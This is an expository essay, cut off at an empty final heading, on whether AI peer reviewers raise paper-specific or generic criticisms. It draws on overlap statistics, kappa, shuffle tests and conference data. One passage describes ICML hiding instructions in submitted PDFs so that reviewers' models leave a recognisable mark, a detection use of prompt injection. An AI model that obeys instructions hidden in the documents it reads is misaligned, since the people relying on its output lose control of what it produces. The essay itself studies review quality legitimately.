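# Whether AI Reviewers' Criticisms Are Specific to the Paper or Generic

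## What AI reviewers write and what can make a criticism generic

Scientific journals and conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. An editor or a conference committee sends a submitted paper to a few researchers who work on related questions. Each of them writes a review of its strengths and weaknesses and usually gives it a score. The authors can often reply before someone more senior (at computer science conferences, an "area chair") weighs the reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. Reviewers are almost always unpaid, and much of the work falls on graduate students, postdocs and junior professors, as Verma notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026).

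Submissions to ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). One response to the growing reviewing load is to let AI write reviews, officially at some conferences and secretly at others. An AI reviewer is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that reads a paper and writes a review of it, sometimes with tools such as web search and code execution.

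Authors complain that many of AI reviewers' objections would fit almost any paper. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, lists some common ones: requests for a bigger test set, for more clarification, and for more "ablations" (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed) when the paper already has very similar ones. One author reported a review with 40 AI-generated questions. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, quote two stock questions, "can you provide more details" and "how sensitive is the method". Human reviewers ask these things too.

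### How an AI reviewer works

In the simplest setup, someone gives a language model the paper and some instructions, and the model writes the review. Baumann and colleagues ran AI reviewers that take a PDF and return a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe something more elaborate. They built it around OpenAI's GPT-5 for AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. It works like this:

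1. Software converts the PDF into text with markup for equations and tables. The model gets both versions, because in early trials it misread notation and tables when it had only the PDF.
2. The model examines the paper in five stages. "Story" covers the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main claim. "Presentation" is about clarity and organisation. "Evaluations" covers datasets, metrics, statistics and baselines (the rival methods that the authors compare theirs with). "Correctness" covers equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables, and "significance" sets the paper against closely related published work. The model can run Python code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. Each stage starts from the output of the earlier ones.
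3. The model compiles its findings into a draft review.
4. It rereads the draft against the paper and flags unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations.
5. It revises the draft into a final review with a synopsis, a summary, strengths, weaknesses and references. There is no score and no recommendation.

A second model then screened the reviews for things like offensive language or leaked author names, and people inspected whatever it flagged.

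An AI reviewer can also have access to a paper's source code and other files. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, gave language models the manuscript, supplements, figures and source code of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with a command line and web search. They told the models to write at most five criticisms under *Nature*'s six review criteria, each with a main claim and quoted evidence. In a review of a paper on simulating how molecules move, the AI reviewer objected that the central calculation can fail when a certain matrix becomes nearly singular. It quoted the sentence in the paper that introduces the calculation, the line of code that passes the matrix unchecked to a standard library routine, and the warning in that library's documentation. It also reported that the code raised an error on such a matrix. Unlike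 "can you provide more details", this criticism could not be used in a review of a different paper without rewriting nearly all of it.

AI review systems, whatever their design, use the same instructions for every paper. The AAAI system examines the datasets and baselines of every submission, so its reviews necessarily cover similar topics. AAAI also tells human reviewers to assess every paper's significance, novelty, soundness, relevance and clarity. Two reviews can each have a paragraph on datasets, but one can identify a fatal mistake while the other asks for more data. Shared topics are therefore weak evidence that the criticisms are generic.

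So it makes sense to judge criticisms one at a time. Kim, Yoon and colleagues use the term *review item* for one criticism of one aspect of a paper. The human reviews in their sample contained 8.8 items on average, and one contained 72. They split each item into a target (the part of the paper at issue), a criticism (what is wrong with it) and the evidence. If one reviewer says Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says its colours are hard to tell apart, the two items have the same target but different criticisms.

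### How widely people use them

The AAAI-26 pilot gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review, alongside at least two human reviews. All the AI reviews were generated in less than a day, at under a dollar per paper. The organisers also surveyed authors and reviewers, and tested the system on papers with deliberately inserted errors. King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, from late October 2026, still called the pilot the largest deployment to date. AAAI is continuing it for the 2027 conference, where human reviewers see the AI review only after submitting their own.

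Some reviewers also have a model write their reviews without saying so. ICLR, another large machine learning conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can check them. Emi, whose company Pangram Labs sells AI-text detection, reports that its detector labelled 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. That is 21% of the 75,800 reviews in the dataset that Baumann and colleagues analysed.

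The figure is probably somewhat high. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, had language models polish the grammar and flow of human-written reviews, and found that Pangram's detector classed 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated. At that rate, polishing would account for only about 2,350 of the 15,899, even if every ICLR reviewer had polished with AI. The count also likely includes some reviews that a model expanded from a person's own notes, which are harder to classify.

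Newer figures exist for ICML 2026, but none of them is the share of reviews that a model wrote outright, so the ICLR figure remains the better estimate of that share, at least for one conference. ICML banned AI use for some reviewers and let others use it to understand the paper and polish their wording, but not to judge the paper. According to Kim, Deng and colleagues, Pangram's detector rated 52.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 37.0% under the looser rule. In their anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, as did 91.5% of the others. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) counts only 795 violating reviews, about 1% of the total. ICML found these by hiding instructions in the PDFs that would make a model leave a recognisable mark in its output, a method that works only on reviewers who upload the PDF and keep the wording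 that comes back.

Authors also increasingly receive AI criticism before they submit. ICLR (2026) offered authors private feedback from a Google tool for a week in September 2026, after similar programmes at ICML and other conferences. This may contribute to complaints about generic reviews, because even an apt criticism can feel like boilerplate to an author who has already seen it. Emi points out that an author who has already asked a model for criticism learns little when a reviewer sends back the same obvious points.

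### Four objections to one paper

Take an invented example. A team trains a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, all of them from one hospital. The team shuffles the images and sets a fifth of them aside for testing. Table 2 of the paper shows how many sick patients the model catches and how many healthy ones it clears, with a confidence interval (a range that expresses statistical uncertainty) beside each number. Table 3 gives the overall accuracy, 94%. The reviews contain these four objections:

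- **A.** "Evaluate on more datasets."
- **B.** "Test on X-rays from a second hospital."
- **C.** "Some patients in the test set also appear in the training set, so the accuracy in Table 3 is inflated."
- **D.** "Table 2 gives no confidence intervals."

Most people would call A generic and C specific but hesitate over the other two, because the word "specific" covers several properties. A criticism is *paper-matched* if it fits the paper under review better than it fits other papers. Its *recurrence* is how often the same criticism, or the same wording, appears in reviews of different papers. It is *anchored* if it names or quotes the part of the paper it is about. It can also be correct or incorrect.

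| Objection | Paper-matched? | Recurs across papers? | Anchored? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. More datasets | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| B. Second hospital | Depends on the comparison | Yes, among single-hospital studies | No | Yes |
| C. Shared patients | Yes | Rarely in this form | Yes, to Table 3 | Yes |
| D. No confidence intervals | No | Yes | Yes, to Table 2 | No |

Objection A would apply equally well to a paper on translation or robot arms, but it is also true of this one. Scanners and patients differ between hospitals, and the paper doesn't show that the model works anywhere else. An author who dismisses A as boilerplate is ignoring what may be the study's biggest limitation. A is still unhelpful, because it leaves the author to work out which datasets to use and why.

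A *template objection* is a criticism that a reviewer raises against many papers with little regard to what each one contains. Criticism A certainly looks like one, but we can't tell from the wording alone, because two reviewers could write identical reviews of this paper for different reasons. One may have noticed that all the X-rays come from a single hospital and put the point lazily, while the other may write the same sentence about every paper.

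B is a better-worded version of the lazy reviewer's point. It mentions X-rays and hospitals, and it tells the authors what to do. B clearly belongs to the pneumonia paper rather than to a paper on translation, but changing one word would make it fit another single-hospital study, such as one of skin photographs. Whether B counts as paper-matched therefore depends on the other papers in the comparison, and comparing with random papers makes it look more specific than it is. Real reviews contain similar criticisms. Emi reproduces an AI-generated question about a system for reading degraded documents that asks for a test on "real-world degraded documents (e.g., historical document datasets)" because the authors had degraded theirs artificially. The nouns come from the paper, but the request would suit any study that relies on artificial data.

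B can still be a good criticism. If a hundred teams each test at only one hospital, a good reviewer will raise B a hundred times and be right every time. A criticism can recur often because the reviewer raises it regardless of what the paper says, or because many papers in the field have the same flaw.

C depends on how this team split its data. They shuffled images rather than patients, so a patient with three X-rays may have two in the training set and one in the test set. The model can then recognize that patient's ribs or pacemaker and repeat the diagnosis from training, which raises its accuracy without making it better at detecting pneumonia. To find this, a reviewer has to connect the description of the split with the number in Table 3.

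Even C has a generic version, "there may be data leakage" (overlap between training and test data). A reviewer who writes that about every medical imaging paper will be right about this one by luck. A criticism reflects attention rather than luck if it is *responsive*, meaning that it appears when the flaw is present and disappears when it is not. The table doesn't include responsiveness because it can't be judged from a single review. Testing it requires a second copy of the paper that differs only in that the team split the data by patient. If the reviewer drops the objection for that copy, the original split probably prompted it.

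D is hard to classify because it names a table and a concrete defect, but the supposedly missing intervals are in the table. It fits any paper whose Table 2 lacks intervals better than it fits this one. An editor skimming the reviews might still think the reviewer had read closely. The mistake is plausible, since Biswas and colleagues added the text version of each paper because their model had misread tables. Because D names a specific table, the authors can refute it in a sentence by pointing there, whereas they have nothing to point to in response to A.

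No two rows of the table match, so whether a reviewer is specific or generic is several questions, whose answers can differ. The question an editor acts on affects which criticisms get through. An editor who threw out every objection that appears in many reviews would keep A and B from the pneumonia team, though both are true. An editor who trusted every objection that cites a table would accept D as well as C.

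## How much reviewers of the same paper agree

Two reviewers of the pneumonia paper might both recommend rejecting it but have no criticism in common. One might object that patients appear in both the training set and the test set, and the other that X-rays from a single hospital are too little evidence. Reviewers can also make the same criticism but disagree about how serious it is. Both might notice the shared patients, but one might call the problem fatal while the other expects the authors to fix it in an afternoon by splitting the data again.

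Agreement on verdicts is much easier to measure than agreement on criticisms. Every reviewer picks a verdict from the same short list, so a researcher only has to count the matches. Criticisms don't come from a fixed list, so someone has to split each review into items, decide when two items make the same point, and choose what to divide the number of matches by. The choice of divisor alone can change the result by a factor of eight.

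Kim, Yoon and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly judged AI reviewers by whether their scores or recommendations match those of human reviewers. A model could pass such a test by guessing the right score, even if its criticisms were generic.

### Agreement on verdicts

Raw agreement is misleading when reviewers reject most papers. Two reviewers who each reject 80 papers out of 100 at random, without opening any of them, will still agree on about 68. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

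kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often reviewers would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but picked papers at random. Suppose two reviewers each accept 20 papers out of 100, and 10 of these are the same papers. They then both reject 70, so they agree on 80. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 0 means that reviewers agreed no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed, so these two are a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

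Real reviewers do worse than this pair. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean kappa of 0.17. At the acceptance rates in the example, reviewers with that kappa would agree on about 73 papers out of 100, compared with 68 for the reviewers who never opened them. When reviewers gave ratings instead of verdicts, only about a third of the variation in the ratings came from differences between manuscripts that the reviewers agreed on. True agreement may be even lower, because larger studies reported less of it, and Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when they happened to find high agreement.

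A conference decision pools several reviewers' opinions, so it should be more stable than one person's. NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, has twice tested how stable its decisions are. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited the first test, which they had run as programme chairs in 2014. They divided the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about 10% of the submissions to both. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

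The two committees agreed more than they would have by chance. Each accepted only about 26% of the papers, so if both had chosen at random at the same rates, each would have rejected about three quarters of the other's choices instead of about half. They would have accepted about 11 of the same papers instead of 22, and disagreed on about 64 instead of 43.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) gives nearly the same result:

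| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that both committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement from random decisions | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Same share from random decisions | 74% | 77% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

The second experiment was worth running because the first was small. From the 2014 data, Cortes and Lawrence could estimate only that between 38% and 64% of accepted papers would have been accepted again if the review process had been rerun.

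They also looked at where the disagreement came from by modelling each review score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the remainder, which is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. With strictness removed, shared quality and personal opinion contributed about equally. A simulation with that much personal opinion and three reviewers per paper produced roughly as much inconsistency as the real committees showed.

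Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, pairs of scientists independently judged whether each of 908 review items was correct. They agreed on 85.8%, but kappa was 0.28. Both scientists called most items correct, so they would have agreed on about 80% by chance, which left little room for agreement beyond chance. The two NeurIPS experiments had similar acceptance rates, so their kappas can be compared with each other, but comparing either with the 0.17 for journals is riskier.

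Reviewers can all do their job well and still disagree on the verdict. An editor may deliberately pick a specialist in the method and a generalist who knows the wider field, and the two will often rate a paper differently. Bornmann and colleagues cite the argument that reviewers who agree too much are redundant, and that the editor should have chosen a more varied group. They also note that very few researchers had compared reviewers' comments to find out why verdicts differ.

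### What human reviewers have in common

Kappa doesn't apply directly to criticisms. It corrects for chance agreement, which depends partly on how often both reviewers say no, and there is no limit to the criticisms that neither reviewer raised. Researchers therefore report the share of criticisms that two reviews have in common, which does not itself correct for chance.

Human reviewers of the same paper show little agreement. In a 1990 *American Psychologist* article whose title begins "But the reviewers are making different criticisms of my paper!", Fiske and Fogg found that two reviewers usually had no critical point in common. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) cites this finding.

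Gusev's own data suggest that this still held thirty years later in a different field. In reviews for ICLR 2020, before ChatGPT existed, a review contained about seven criticisms, and two reviews of the same paper had an average of 0.48 criticisms in common. Since a pair can only share a whole number of criticisms, at least half of the pairs shared none.

A review form can push reviewers towards the same topics by asking them all the same questions. *Structured peer review*, a report on a pilot at 23 Elsevier journals, gives the agreement on each question across 107 manuscripts. Partial agreement was highest, at 72%, on the manuscript's flow and structure. Even with shared questions, reviewers agreed least on the matters that decide whether a paper is right, with 53% agreement on whether the data supported the conclusions and 52% on the statistics. These percentages aren't corrected for chance,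 so agreement on those two questions may be quite weak.

### AI reviewers of 82 papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in the physical, biological and health sciences. The journals had published the human reviews, and the authors had posted their manuscripts as they stood before review, so the AI reviewers could read what the human reviewers had read. The AI reviewers were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, and newer models have since replaced all three. The researchers blocked the models from searching the publishers' sites, which contained the published versions and the human reviews. Each model wrote one review per paper and was limited to five items, a limit the human reviewers did not have.

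Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating the quality of 2,960 human and AI review items. Measuring the overlap between reviews required comparing 65,704 pairs of items, so instead of asking the scientists to do it, the researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, after testing it on 164 pairs that people had labelled.

Two items count as overlapping if they have the same target and make the same criticism of it, whatever evidence they cite.

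By this rule, about 21% of item pairs from two AI reviewers overlapped, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. When one reviewer was an AI and the other a human, 5.1% of pairs overlapped, with an uncertainty range of 0.3% to 9.0%.

The researchers also measured coverage, meaning the share of a human reviewer's items that have a counterpart in someone else's review of the same paper:

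| Share of a human reviewer's items | Another human | One AI reviewer | Three AI reviewers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same target | 43.8% | 64.2% | 83.0% |
| Same target and same criticism | 25.8% | 27.1% | 46.3% |

An AI reviewer therefore repeated a human's criticisms about as often as a second human did, even though it listed half as many items. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI reviews are unrelated to the paper, unless human reviewers also rely on stock objections.

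An author who replaced three human reviewers with three AI reviewers would still get comments on most of the same parts of the paper, but would lose more than half of the humans' specific criticisms.

Three AI reviewers together covered 46.3% of the human criticisms. If each had covered 27% independently of the others, they would have covered about 61%. Some of that shortfall would appear with any reviewers, because certain criticisms are hard for everyone to come up with, but the rest is probably due to the AI reviewers repeating one another.

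### Why 3% and 26% describe the same reviews

Human reviewers overlapped on about 3% of pairs, yet another human covered about 26% of a reviewer's criticisms. Both numbers describe the same reviews.

Suppose two reviews of the pneumonia paper, one with eight items and one with five, share a single criticism. Pairing each item in one review with each item in the other gives 8 × 5 = 40 pairs, of which one matches, so the pair rate is 2.5%. But the longer review covers one of the shorter review's five items, or 20%. The pair rate is much lower because most of the pairs could not have matched. A complaint about shared patients, for example, can match at most one or two of the other reviewer's points.

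The study's averages fit this arithmetic. Two average human reviews, with 8.8 items each, form about 77 pairs of items. At the more exact match rate of 3.4%, between two and three of those pairs match, which would cover about 30% of the items in a review. The measured figure is slightly lower, at 25.8%, as expected if some items match more than one item in the other review.

The same arithmetic explains part of the gap between 21% and 3%. If two reviewers write identical lists of four items, 4 of the 16 pairs match, or 25%. With nine items each, 9 of the 81 pairs match, or 11%. Longer lists lower the pair rate even when agreement is perfect, and the AI reviews averaged only 4.2 items because of the five-item limit. The AI reviewers reached about 88% of the highest rate possible for lists of their average length, and the humans reached about 30%. These figures are rough, and the 88% is probably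 too high because one item can match two. They still suggest that AI reviewers repeated each other about three times as much as humans did, rather than six or seven times as much.

A limit of five items may also raise overlap less mechanically, by making reviewers keep only the most prominent problems. Human reviewers limited to five items might also agree more, but the study can't test this because it has no human reviews written under that limit.

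On the test set, the model that judged the pairs wrongly matched 3.2% of those that did not overlap. When only about 3% of human pairs truly overlap, false matches are about as common as real ones. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction relies on an error rate estimated from a small sample. If the true rate of false matches were 5%, the same raw counts would put human overlap near 1%. If it were 2%, human overlap would be near 5%. The figure for AI pairs would stay between 19% and 22%. The finding that AI reviewers overlap more is therefore solid, but the exact human figure is uncertain.

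### Rising overlap at ICLR

Kim, Yoon and colleagues generated their AI reviews for the study. Gusev instead measured overlap in reviews that conferences and journals had received, both from people who used AI and from people who did not. Overlap changed most at ICLR, rising from 12.0% in the reviews for 2026 to 21.3% in those for 2027.

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, first reads one review at a time and lists every problem that would need its own fix, with a quotation for each. In a separate call, the model takes the lists from all reviews of a paper and groups the criticisms that a single fix could address. Requests to compare the method with two different baselines count as separate problems. The overlap of two reviews is the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. The two invented reviews above, with eight and five items and one in common, would score 20%.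 Gusev averages this over the pairs of reviews for each paper and then over papers.

Gusev checked the first step by running the model on reviews that Kim, Yoon and colleagues had split into items by hand, and its quotations fell in 96.7% of the items. The only check on the grouping step is against other language models. Luna found 78% of the matches made by a majority of three other models, and 84% of its own matches agreed with that majority. When each model did both steps by itself on one set of test papers, overlap ranged from 10.9% to 14.8%, so the level depends on which model is used. The rise from 2026 to 2027 appeared with all four models and ranged from 7.0 to 9.6 points on the test papers.

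Longer reviews don't explain the rise in agreement, since the average number of criticisms per review only went from 7.2 to 7.3. The average number that two reviews shared rose from 0.61 to 1.10. In 2027, a third review added 5.46 new problems to the first two, down from 6.12. That is a real loss for authors, though three quarters of the third review's criticisms were still new.

Overlap rose by smaller amounts elsewhere. It went from 8.4% to 11.6% at ICML between 2025 and 2026, and from 8.0% to 9.1% at NeurIPS between 2024 and 2025. It also rose at the F1000 and PLOS journals.

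AI is the obvious suspect. Gusev ran a detector called MELD on every review, with the threshold set so that it flagged about one in a thousand reviews from before 2023. It flagged 44.6% of the ICLR reviews for 2026 and 62.7% of those for 2027. These figures are far above the 21% that Emi's detector labelled as fully AI-generated in 2026, at least partly because MELD also catches edited text: it flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. The pairs of reviews at ICLR divide as follows:

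| Pair of reviews | Share of pairs, 2026 | Share of pairs, 2027 | Overlap, 2026 | Overlap, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither flagged | 32.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One flagged | 46.6% | 44.6% | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Both flagged | 21.3% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 27.5% |

Nearly all of the rise in overlap from 2026 to 2027 happened within each kind of pair, especially pairs where both reviews were flagged, whose overlap almost doubled. Because AI reviews resemble each other, more reviewers using AI would also raise the total, but only slightly. If each kind of pair had kept its 2026 overlap and only the shares had changed, the total would have gone from 12.0% to about 12.6%. Perhaps more people let a model choose the criticisms in 2027, where in 2026 they had used it for wording, or perhaps the models themselves changed. MELD can't distinguish between these explanations, because a flag doesn't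 identify which model someone used or what they used it for.

Gusev also compared reviews of the same paper, using papers that had at least two flagged and two unflagged reviews. This removes differences between papers, such as some having more obvious flaws than others. Two flagged reviews overlapped 4.5 points more than two unflagged ones in 2026 and 2027 combined. This gap is much smaller than the 13 points between the top and bottom rows of the table for 2027.

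Gusev tested two other explanations for the 4.5-point gap and found little support for either. The first is that AI prose is uniform and therefore easier to match. But when a model polished pairs of human reviews from before ChatGPT, their overlap rose by only 0.5 points, and when it rewrote them from an outline of their content, overlap rose by 0.9 points. The second is that the detector picks out people who write conventional reviews with or without AI. Gusev took reviews from 2020 to 2023, when nearly all were human-written, flagged the 45% with the highest detector scores, and found no such gap. In 2020, the high-scoring reviews overlapped less than the others.

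None of this shows how much of the rise AI caused. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, and those who did may have been busier or further from their own field, and so more likely to raise obvious points even without it. In 2026, ICML randomly assigned reviewers to one of its two AI rules, but the public records don't show which rule applied to which review.

Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, by 3.7 points. Gusev speculates that some of these reviewers may have taken their points from a model and written them up in their own words, which text detectors can't identify. A second detector, GigaCheck, flagged almost the same share of ICLR reviews in both years, 16.5% and 16.8%, so whether AI use appears to have increased between those years depends on the detector.

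The review form also changed in 2027, from asking for strengths and weaknesses to asking for "critical strengths" and "critical weaknesses". Reviewers who list only what they consider critical may well agree more, for the same reason that they could under a five-item limit. ICLR's form has affected the measured overlap before. In 2023 it had a separate field on clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility, and deleting that field's text lowered the overlap by 1.1 points. But a new form should affect all reviewers, and overlap rose by 13.4 points in pairs with two flagged reviews, compared with 3.7 points in unflagged pairs. The form could explain that difference only if it influenced reviewers who use AI much more than those who don't, which is possible if AI users paste its questions into a model.

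The measured rise may be somewhat too large, because Luna misses more matches in papers without flagged reviews, and there were fewer such papers in 2027. AI use probably still accounts for a good part of the rise.

### What agreement can come from

If two AI reviewers of the pneumonia paper both ask for X-rays from a second hospital, they may have seen the same flaw, or they may both make such requests out of habit. An overlap score counts one shared criticism in either case, so it can't distinguish the two.

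Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers based on their number of references would agree consistently but still make the wrong decisions. Similarly, two copies of a model given the same instructions could produce identical lists of template objections, which would count as 100% overlap.

One result in Gusev's data seems to bear on which source matters more. The model marked a criticism as specific if it named something concrete in the paper, such as a table, a dataset or a rival method. When only specific criticisms were counted, overlap in 2027 was 20.6% instead of 21.3%, and the rise since 2026 was just as large. So the rise did not come from sentences that anyone could paste unchanged into most reviews. But naming a table shows only that a criticism refers to something in the paper. The false complaint about missing confidence intervals in Table 2 would count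 as specific, and two reviewers could easily share it.

The other result comes from grouping reviews of four different ICLR papers as if they all belonged to one. Overlap was then 0.2% in 2026 and 0.1% in 2027. This shows that the model doesn't merge unrelated complaints, but it is weak evidence about whether reviewers fill in a template with each paper's nouns, because two criticisms match only if one fix would answer both. A request for X-rays from a second hospital and a request for skin photographs from a second hospital need different fixes, so they don't match, even if they come from the same habit.

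Low overlap isn't good evidence of specificity either. Human reviewers may share so few criticisms because each notices different flaws in the paper. But two reviewers will also never overlap if one asks every author for error bars and the other always asks for a clearer introduction, and both could make these requests without reading past the abstract.

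## Whether a review fits its own paper better than another paper

Suppose an AI reviewer makes ten criticisms of the pneumonia paper, and a human reviewer makes three of the same ones. To find out whether those three are stock complaints, a researcher can run a *shuffle test*, which compares the same AI review with a human review of a different paper. Stock complaints should match there too.

### The test on GPT-4

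Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, ran a large shuffle test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced. They used 3,096 papers from *Nature* and 14 related journals and 1,709 papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023, along with the human reviews. They proceeded in five steps:

1. GPT-4 read each paper and wrote a review. It could take in only the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), about half of an average paper from the *Nature* journals.
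2. GPT-4 listed the criticisms in its own review and in each human review.
3. GPT-4 looked for criticisms in the two lists that meant the same thing, and rated how similar each pair was. The researchers kept only pairs rated "strongly related" or higher, because people often disagreed with the weaker matches.
4. The researchers calculated the overlap, here the share of the AI review's criticisms that had a match in one human review.
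5. They paired each AI review with human reviews of a different paper and measured the overlap again.

| Average overlap | *Nature* journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| AI review and human review of the same paper | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| Two human reviews of the same paper | 28.58% | 35.25% |
| AI review and human review of a different paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |

When comparing two human reviewers, the researchers counted only as many of the first reviewer's criticisms as GPT-4 had made, so that longer human reviews would not distort the comparison. On the same paper, GPT-4 agreed with a human reviewer about as often as a second human did. After the swap, almost all of the agreement disappeared.

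Three of the researchers checked the matching by hand on 12,035 pairs of criticisms and found 780 true matches. GPT-4 had found 685 of these and wrongly matched another 197 pairs, for an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false matches) of 82.4%. It did better at listing the criticisms, with an F1 of 96.8%. GPT-4's total of 882 matches overstated the overlap by about 13%, so the true figure for the *Nature* journals may be nearer 27% than 31%, but errors of this size can't explain a fall to 0.43%.

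### What authors thought of the same reviewer

Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers in AI and computational biology to upload one of their own papers and rate GPT-4's feedback on it. Most found the feedback helpful, but fewer were impressed by its specificity. Only 14% called it more specific than many peer reviewers, 17.3% called it about as specific, and 32.9% called it less specific than many reviewers but more specific than some. The remaining 36% or so presumably ranked it below peer reviewers in general, whereas only 17.5% ranked it below human feedback for helpfulness. The participants had volunteered to try an AI reviewer, so authors in general might be harsher.

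About two thirds of these authors therefore thought GPT-4 was less specific than many human reviewers, although it matched human criticisms about as often as other humans did. One reason may be that matching by meaning ignores detail. In the ICLR sample, GPT-4 complained that one paper "lacks a thorough comparison with existing methods". A human reviewer who objected to the comparisons in another paper said that the rival methods should have used the same two training objectives as the authors' own. If both comments had been about the same paper, a lenient matcher could have counted them as one criticism, even though only the human reviewer told the authors what to change.

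A vague statement can match several specific ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that one broad compliment from an AI reviewer matched six strengths that human reviewers had listed. The problem was much smaller for weaknesses. Liang and colleagues counted weaknesses, so it probably inflated their figures only a little.

### What the drop proves

The argument from the shuffle test has two premises and a conclusion:

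1. If GPT-4's reviews were wholly generic, they would match human reviews of other papers about as well as human reviews of their own papers.
2. They matched human reviews of other papers far less.
3. Therefore, GPT-4's reviews were not wholly generic.

This is a good argument against the extreme claim that GPT-4 wrote the same review for every paper. That claim is false, but few people would defend it if pressed, and the argument doesn't rule out weaker versions.

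The first premise holds only if the matcher can recognise a stock complaint when its nouns change. A matcher that compares meanings treats objection B as different from a request that a translation paper test a second language pair, even if both come from the same habit. Objection B therefore passes the shuffle test because of its vocabulary alone.

The test also misses stock complaints that human reviewers rarely make. About 42% of GPT-4's criticisms of the *Nature* papers matched none made by the human reviewers of the same paper. Such criticisms add nothing to the overlap before the swap, so they can't make it fall or keep it from falling. If an AI review had three criticisms that a human shared and seven stock complaints that no human would make, its overlap could drop from 30% before the swap to 0% after it, almost exactly as GPT-4's reviews did. The worry is realistic because GPT-4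 raised some topics, such as the wider implications of the research, much more often than humans did.

Reviews can differ between papers simply because their topics differ, and a reviewer can learn the topic from the title. So differences between GPT-4's reviews don't show that it raised each criticism because the paper had that flaw.

### Which paper to swap in

The size of the drop depends on what the researchers swap in. Suppose an AI review of the pneumonia paper contains objection B, and a researcher compares it with human reviews of four other papers:

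| Other paper | What its human reviewer asks for | Does B match? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation system | More languages | No |
| Pneumonia model tested at three hospitals | Clearer figures | No |
| Skin disease model tested at one hospital | Photographs from a second hospital | Only under a loose rule |
| Pneumonia model tested at one hospital | X-rays from a second hospital | Yes |

The translation paper makes the test too easy because any mention of X-rays prevents a match. The test is unfair with the other single-hospital pneumonia study, because B counts as generic even though it is correct about both papers.

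The shuffle test compares an AI review of one paper with what humans wrote about another, which the AI reviewer never reads. So even if the other paper is the three-hospital study, which seems ideal because it has the same topic without the flaw, the test can't show whether the AI reviewer would have asked that team for a second hospital too.

Liang and colleagues chose the other paper differently for their two sets of papers. For the *Nature* journals, it came from the same journal and the same broad category, such as biological sciences or physical sciences. For ICLR, it was any paper from the same year. A random ICLR paper may well be the closer match, because ICLR papers are nearly all about machine learning and many use the same datasets and kinds of experiment, while "biological sciences" covers both bird migration and bacterial enzymes.

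This could explain why a tenth of the overlap remained after the swap at ICLR, compared with about a seventieth at the *Nature* journals. The remaining matches may be stock complaints, flaws that many machine learning papers share, or both.

### Repeating the test with newer models

Liang's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, restates the 2023 figures for GPT-4. The closest later repetition is Gusev's comparison across ICLR papers, whose reviews came from people and a mixture of unidentified models. For 2027, overlap was 21.3% between reviews of the same paper and 0.1% between reviews of different papers. When four newer models each listed and matched the points in a smaller set of conference and journal reviews, overlap across papers was still at most 1.0%.

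Gusev's stricter matching rule is probably why the 2027 drop looks far more impressive than GPT-4's drop from 39.23% to 3.91%. Under this rule, criticisms of two different papers hardly ever match. The rule also lowers overlap within papers. For ICLR 2022 and 2023, Gusev measured overlaps of 10.0% and 10.8% between reviewers, whereas Liang and colleagues found 35.25% between human reviewers in a sample from the same two years.

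So newer reviews pass the shuffle test easily, as GPT-4's did. Because the rules differ, the figures can't show whether AI reviewers have become more specific since 2023.

### Specificity as a score

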